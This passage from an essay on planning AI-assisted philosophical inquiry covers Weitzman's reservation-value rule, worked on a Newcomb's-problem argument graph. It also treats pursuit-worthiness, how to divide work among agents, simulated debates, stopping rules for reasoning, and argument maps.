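Since many philosophical arguments have several doubtful premises, a system should estimate the value of short plans as well as single steps. Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If knowing the full truth would improve a decision by $50,000 on average and each investigation costs $1,000, the best policy averages no more than 50 investigations.

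The shortcut can still work well in practice. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) showed that its assumption is untenable in general, but they still used it in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search method that evaluated positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested agents that explicitly decide what work to do next. Across four benchmarks and three frontier models, these agents often kept improving with more computation after agents without this step had levelled off.

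Formulas like PUCT, which provers use to choose among tactics, come from a different tradition, the study of *bandit* problems. In these problems, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and wins or loses real money on every trial. Hay and colleagues point out that a trial inside a search is only a simulation, so examining a bad option takes no more computation than examining a good one. Bandit methods therefore avoid unpromising options too much, and they have no rule for stopping.

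### Which branch to explore first

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found an exact solution for one kind of search. A searcher has several options with unknown rewards, can pay to learn the reward of any one of them, and finally keeps only the best reward found. Each option has a *reservation value* z, which satisfies

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where c is the cost of exploring the option and X is its unknown reward. If the searcher already had a reward of exactly z, exploring this option would be expected to gain just enough to cover its cost. The searcher should always explore the option with the highest z next, and stop once the best reward found exceeds the z of every unexplored option.

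If an option is worth exploring and yields R with probability p and nothing otherwise, the equation gives z = R − c/p. Suppose branch A yields 10 with probability 0.2 and has c = 1, while branch B yields 4 with probability 0.9 and has c = 0.5.

| Branch | Expected payoff minus cost | Reservation value z |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1.0 | 10 − 1/0.2 = 5.0 |
| B | 0.9 × 4 − 0.5 = 3.1 | 4 − 0.5/0.9 ≈ 3.4 |

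The searcher should explore A first, even though B looks much better. Starting with A yields 3.48 on average, compared with 3.38 for starting with B. A searcher who starts with B will explore A too, whatever B yields, because even a payoff of 4 is below A's reservation value. Starting with A makes it possible to skip B if A succeeds, which happens a fifth of the time and saves 0.5.

The result depends on being able to explore both branches. A searcher with money for only one should choose B. Weitzman concludes that unlikely options with high payoffs are good candidates to investigate early, even though they will often fail. How badly an option might turn out doesn't affect its place in the order, since the searcher can always keep something else.

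*Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to language models, using a small add-on trained to predict how likely a model is to reach the right answer if it reasons for longer. For a correct answer worth 1, the score for continuing a line of reasoning is 1 − λt/p, where t is the number of additional tokens, λ is the penalty per token and p is the predicted chance of success. This is Weitzman's formula with R = 1 and c = λt. On four mathematics benchmarks, stopping unpromising reasoning early reduced computation by up to 26% without lowering accuracy.

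*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) covers a case where the searcher doesn't know the distribution of rewards in advance. Its system samples answers from a model, estimates the reservation value from the scores so far, and stops only when the best score exceeds an optimistic version of that estimate. It performed as well as the usual method, which generates a fixed number of answers, while generating 15–35% fewer. However, a reward model supplied the scores, so in philosophy the system might just find a persuasive bad argument sooner.

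### Applying the rule to Newcomb's problem

Suppose an AI developer wants one well-supported argument on which to base a policy for how its systems should act when others can predict their actions. The argument graph for Newcomb's problem has three branches. The numbers below are invented, and each payoff rates how useful the argument would be if it succeeded, from 0 to 10.

| Branch | Payoff | Chance of success | Cost | Payoff minus cost, on average | z |
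|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop the simulation objection into a causal argument for one box | 9 | 30% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Strengthen the guidance argument for two boxes | 6 | 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Answer the sign objection to the expected-value argument | 4 | 80% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The simulation branch has the highest potential payoff because it could persuade causal decision theorists to take one box without giving up their theory. Weitzman's rule ranks the branches in the reverse order of their average payoffs. A system that starts with the simulation branch gets an average payoff of about 3.9, compared with 3.6 if it starts with the easy branch and then follows the rule.

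These figures assume that exploring a branch reveals whether it succeeds, but a week of work on the simulation objection would probably produce only a better-informed opinion. If the work ends in a verdict that is right 80% of the time, the verdict on the simulation branch would be favourable 38% of the time. A favourable verdict would raise the branch's chance of success from 30% to 63%, so the argument would be worth about 5.7 instead of 9. If the developer still uses only an argument it has examined, the reservation values become 2.5 for the simulation branch, 2.8 for the guidance branch and 3.2 for the easy one, which reverses their original order.

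The reversal occurs because a favourable verdict on an unlikely claim is often mistaken, so it adds less to the claim's value. Weitzman's advice to try long shots early therefore suits searches that end with a reliable test, such as a proof checker. Where tests are poor, a system should first check whether it can improve them.

Weitzman's rule can be adapted to some searches in which exploration has several stages. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, survey the effects of changing Weitzman's assumptions. If the searcher must finish every stage before taking a reward, a version of the rule that recalculates z after each stage is still optimal. But if the searcher can take an option at any stage, the best policy can be complicated even for two options. Philosophical investigations are of the second kind, since people can act on an argument they have only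 partly examined.

Hay and colleagues give an example in which the searcher can also take an option without examining it. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and examining either subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. If there is no good third option, examining option 1 first gives an average payoff of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with option 2. If a third option is certain to be worth 1, starting with option 2 is better, with an average of 1.20 compared with 1.14. No fixed scores for the options could produce both orders. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) notes that the right order for two options can also depend on what the searcher finds in a third. Beyhaghi and Cai say that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general.

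Weitzman also assumed that the rewards are independent. In the Newcomb graph, a successful simulation objection would defeat the guidance argument and answer the sign objection, so work on one branch changes the prospects of the other two. Weitzman thought it plausible that searchers should favour such informative options, but found no simple rule for this. Beyhaghi and Cai report that, in the general case, no efficient method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best predetermined order would yield. But Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, proves that reservation values remain optimal under a large class of rules for learning about the options during the search.

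A system could therefore use reservation values to make a first ranking, recalculate them whenever a result affects neighbouring arguments, and avoid switching branches over small differences. LEVER uses a redraw margin to avoid such switches in proof search.

### Worth pursuing and worth believing

Weitzman's rule needs a payoff for each branch, and philosophers of science have long debated what that payoff should measure. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished the *context of acceptance*, in which scientists ask whether to treat a theory as true, from the *context of pursuit*, in which they ask whether it deserves more work. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, explain that pursuing an idea includes stating it precisely, applying it to new areas and deriving consequences to test, none of which requires believing it.

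The standards for pursuing a theory also differ from those for accepting it. An analogy is usually weak evidence that a theory is true, but it can be a good reason to explore one. Nyrup similarly argues that if a hypothesis would explain a great deal, that is mainly a reason to study it further, not to believe it. Two incompatible theories can both be worth pursuing. An argument graph therefore needs to store pursuit-worthiness separately from the estimated strength of an argument. Otherwise a system might accept an idea because it is interesting or drop one because it is unproven.

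The economic approach goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, whose 1879 note contained a model for choosing research projects. *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) suggests that the note may have been the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. In *Economy of Research*, Peirce imagines dividing a limited fund of energy, time and money among investigations. Knowledge that leads to other knowledge is more valuable the more trouble it saves later. But as knowledge becomes fuller and more precise, its value grows ever more slowly, so a system should move to another branch well before it has exhausted the current one.

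Duerr and Fischer develop this into a comparison of expected costs and benefits, where the benefits are qualities an idea might turn out to have, such as explanatory power and coherence. They expect competent judges to weigh these qualities against one another rather than calculate an answer, and then to check that their weights give sensible results in familiar cases. This suits philosophy better than a single numerical payoff, but it gives a search less guidance, and models have so far been poor at predicting which directions experts prefer.

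One of their examples is easier for a search to use. Before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider to be informative whether or not the particle existed. The same can be true of a philosophical question, such as whether the simulation objection works against a predictor that doesn't simulate anyone. If it does, causal and evidential decision theorists should agree about many more cases. If it doesn't, developers will know that the two theories still recommend different choices when facing such predictors. A system could look for questions where every likely answer would change several parts of the graph.

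### Dividing the work among many agents

When many agents search together, sending them all to the most promising branch can waste effort, because each extra agent adds less than the one before. The philosopher Philip Kitcher modelled this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose ten scientists can use either of two methods. If all ten use the first, they have a 60% chance of success. If they split evenly, the five using the first method have a 55% chance and the five using the second have a 20% chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one group succeeds is 1 − 0.45 × 0.8 = 64%.

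If each scientist chose the method they thought best, all would choose the first. Kitcher argued that a desire for credit can improve how they divide their effort. If the scientists on a successful method shared the credit equally, each of the ten on the first method could expect a 6% share. One of them would do better to switch to the second method if working on it alone gave an 8% chance of success. A program that controls AI agents can assign them to branches without such an incentive, but it needs an estimate of how quickly the benefit of extra agents declines on each branch.

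Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) examines how a research community can abandon a good idea too early. In the 1950s, a large study that failed to find bacteria in human stomachs led most researchers to abandon the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Decades later, other researchers showed that bacteria cause many of them. In Zollman's model, simulated scientists repeatedly choose between two methods, test the one they currently believe is better, and share the results with the colleagues they are connected to. In highly connected groups, a few misleading results could lead everyone to abandon the better method, and then nobody would collect the evidence needed to correct the mistake. Groups with fewer connections took longer but reached the right answer more often. Stubborn initial beliefs also helped, but a group with both few connections and stubborn beliefs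 could stay divided for too long.

Later work showed that this result depends heavily on the model's settings. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) varied them and found that limited communication helped mainly when the problem was hard, meaning few scientists, little data in each test and only a small difference between the methods. In easier cases, sharing everything was faster and about as reliable as limiting communication. In a model by Borg, Frey, Šešelja and Straßer, where scientists exchange arguments and objections instead of test results, highly connected groups generally did better.

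Philosophical questions resemble the hard cases because each new argument is weak evidence. This supports letting groups of agents work separately for a while, which also keeps them from agreeing too quickly and dropping their starting positions. But the results Zollman's scientists receive favour the better method in the long run, and nobody knows whether philosophical arguments favour the better answer in the same way. The model with arguments and objections, which is closer to an argument graph, supports sharing. A cautious compromise would be to share objections immediately, since any group may need to answer them, but keep judgements about which side is winning private until each group has finished.

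### Simulated debates

In *Debate Dynamics* (2013), the philosopher Gregor Betz used simulated debates to compare ways of choosing the next argument. The simulations contain a fixed set of sentences, and a debater's position marks each sentence as true or false. Each new argument links some premises to a conclusion. A position that accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion becomes incoherent, and the debater then moves to the nearest coherent position.

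With four sentences there are 16 possible positions. The argument that P and Q imply R eliminates the two positions that accept P and Q but reject R. Betz measures how far a debate has progressed by its *inferential density*,

D = (n − log₂ σ) / n

where n is the number of sentences and σ is the number of coherent positions left. D is 0 before anyone has argued, 0.5 when four of the 16 positions remain, and 1 when only one remains.

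Betz compared four strategies, besides introducing arguments at random:

| Strategy | Source of the premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fortify | The speaker's own position | Something the speaker believes |
| Attack | The speaker's own position | The denial of something the opponent believes |
| Convert | The opponent's position | Something the speaker believes |
| Undercut | The opponent's position | The denial of something the opponent believes |

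Debaters tended to move closer to each other and to the truth as arguments accumulated. Strategies that used the opponent's premises were generally better at producing agreement, because such arguments can force opponents to revise their views, whereas they can ignore arguments from premises they reject. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the simulation objection supports taking one box using premises the causal theorist accepts, while the expected-value argument relies on a premise the causal theorist rejects. An argument graph records who accepts which premises, so a system could easily prioritize arguments that use the opponent's own premises.

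Some of the progress towards truth in the simulations follows from their design. Every argument is valid, so none can eliminate the true position, while false positions gradually disappear. The simulated debaters also notice every incoherence and repair it without bias. Real philosophers can misjudge whether an argument is valid and can question whether the sentences mean the same thing throughout.

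The fixed set of sentences is an even bigger simplification. If four of 16 positions remain and someone draws a distinction that adds a fifth sentence, eight of 32 positions remain and D falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A good new idea can therefore make a debate less settled. Several false positions may also stay coherent to the end, so debaters could come to agree on one of them.

### Four ways to stop

A fixed budget is the simplest stopping rule and guarantees that the search ends. But because the budget doesn't depend on what the search finds, the search may stop just before an important result or continue with work that changes nothing. A larger budget doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that longer chains of reasoning are often unrelated to correctness and can even reduce accuracy.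 *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) suggests this may happen because a model whose training favoured features of long answers continues after the benefit to accuracy has nearly disappeared. It proposes assigning reasoning budgets at random to measure what the extra work achieves. Developers of a philosophical search could do the same and record how often additional work changes the recommendation.

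Another rule is to stop when new objections no longer change the answer. *Settle* (2026) trains a model to do something similar. During training, it prompts the model for a short answer at successive points in its reasoning, finds where the answer stops changing, and teaches the model to stop there. The method is easy to adapt to philosophy because it uses only the model's own answers and needs no answer key.

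A stable answer can still be wrong, and it may be stable only because the objections are repetitive. If 30 independent objections in a row fail to change a recommendation, the chance that the next one will change it is probably below 10%, since the 95% upper confidence limit after k failures is about 3/k. After 300 failures the limit is about 1%. But even a 1% chance per objection gives a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100 will change the answer. If all the objections come from similar models, they are not independent and the evidence is much weaker. A search should therefore count distinct kinds of objection and vary their sources before treating the answer as stable.

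Inquiry can also stop once every surviving position supports the same decision, even if the philosophical question is still open. Suppose a precaution for a chatbot costs $10,000 and would prevent harm that the developer values at $1 million if the chatbot has morally important interests. The precaution is worthwhile if the chance that the chatbot has such interests is above 1%. If the surviving positions put that chance anywhere from 5% to 60%, the developer can take the precaution without choosing among them. This rule is usually best for a laboratory with a deadline, because it concentrates effort on disagreements that could change the decision. It stops inquiry too early if the range leaves out a reasonable position or if the developer has misjudged the cost or the harm. A different decision may also need a more exact answer to the same question.

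The last rule is to stop without a verdict and deliver a map of the remaining positions and what each one commits its holders to. In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl argues that maps are the most dependable contribution AI can make to philosophy. Philosophers work with a large network of linked claims, but each paper adds only a small part and nobody writes down the whole. Noichl doubted that the models of 2024 could produce philosophy worth reading, because their simulated debates were stereotypical and they struggled to apply forms of argument in new settings. But they were already good at language tasks of medium complexity and could repeat them thousands of times, which is what making a map requires. Models have improved a lot since then, but the case for maps doesn't depend on models being weak. Noichl notes that maps could also help philosophers work with more capable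 systems.

To test the idea, Noichl collected 1,025 papers on the philosophy of artificial intelligence and built a map in four steps:

1. One language model searched each paper for names of theories, positions and arguments.
2. GPT-4o used these as suggestions, defined each position from the text, and scored the author's attitude to it from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), with the passage that showed the attitude.
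3. A program linked papers that took similar stances and papers on similar topics, then combined the two sets of links.
4. It arranged the papers in two dimensions and marked clusters with the positions that their authors typically accept or reject.

The pilot found 6,059 distinct positions. John Searle's Chinese room argument holds that running a program is not enough for understanding. Papers that accept it and papers that reject it formed neighbouring clusters, and both groups took the expected stances on whether the mind is a kind of computation. Noichl judged the map by whether its structure made sense and did not measure how often GPT-4o misread an author's attitude.

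A map like this records what authors believe but not how well their arguments withstand objections, which a search would have to add from its argument graph. The map could also mislead by giving a weak position the same space as a strong one, or by looking complete when it only covers what people have published. Someone who must act still has to choose among the positions. Maps are most useful when readers have different values or want to understand a debate. A developer could also add a map to a practical recommendation to show which positions would support a different choice.

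### The consideration nobody has examined

All four rules can fail because something is missing from the graph. In the chatbot example, suppose the precaution lets the chatbot end abusive conversations. Someone then points out that the chatbot might cut off people in a crisis, and the developer puts the expected cost of this at $700,000. The precaution now costs $710,000 in total, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the chatbot has morally important interests exceeds 71%. Every surviving position puts that chance at 60% or less, so they all switch from supporting the precaution to opposing it, although nobody has learned anything about the chatbot's interests.

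More work on the recorded positions would not have prevented this mistake. A system needs a separate branch for finding considerations that are not yet in the graph. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studies a similar choice and contrasts it with the one usually studied in research on the value of computation, where more thinking improves the answers of a fixed model. Widening the set of hypotheses brings benefits for as long as the task continues, which is a reason to look for missing considerations early, when a discovery can still redirect most of the work.

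A developer can roughly estimate the value of such a search. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some missing consideration makes the planned decision a mistake costing $200,000, and a dedicated search would find it half the time. The search is then worth up to 0.05 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $5,000. The 5% is the hardest number to justify, but past investigations can provide some evidence. A developer that had closed 100 questions could reopen 20 of them at random, give each to people and models that hadn't seen the earlier work, and count how many conclusions changed. This would still miss any consideration that the new investigators also failed to think of.
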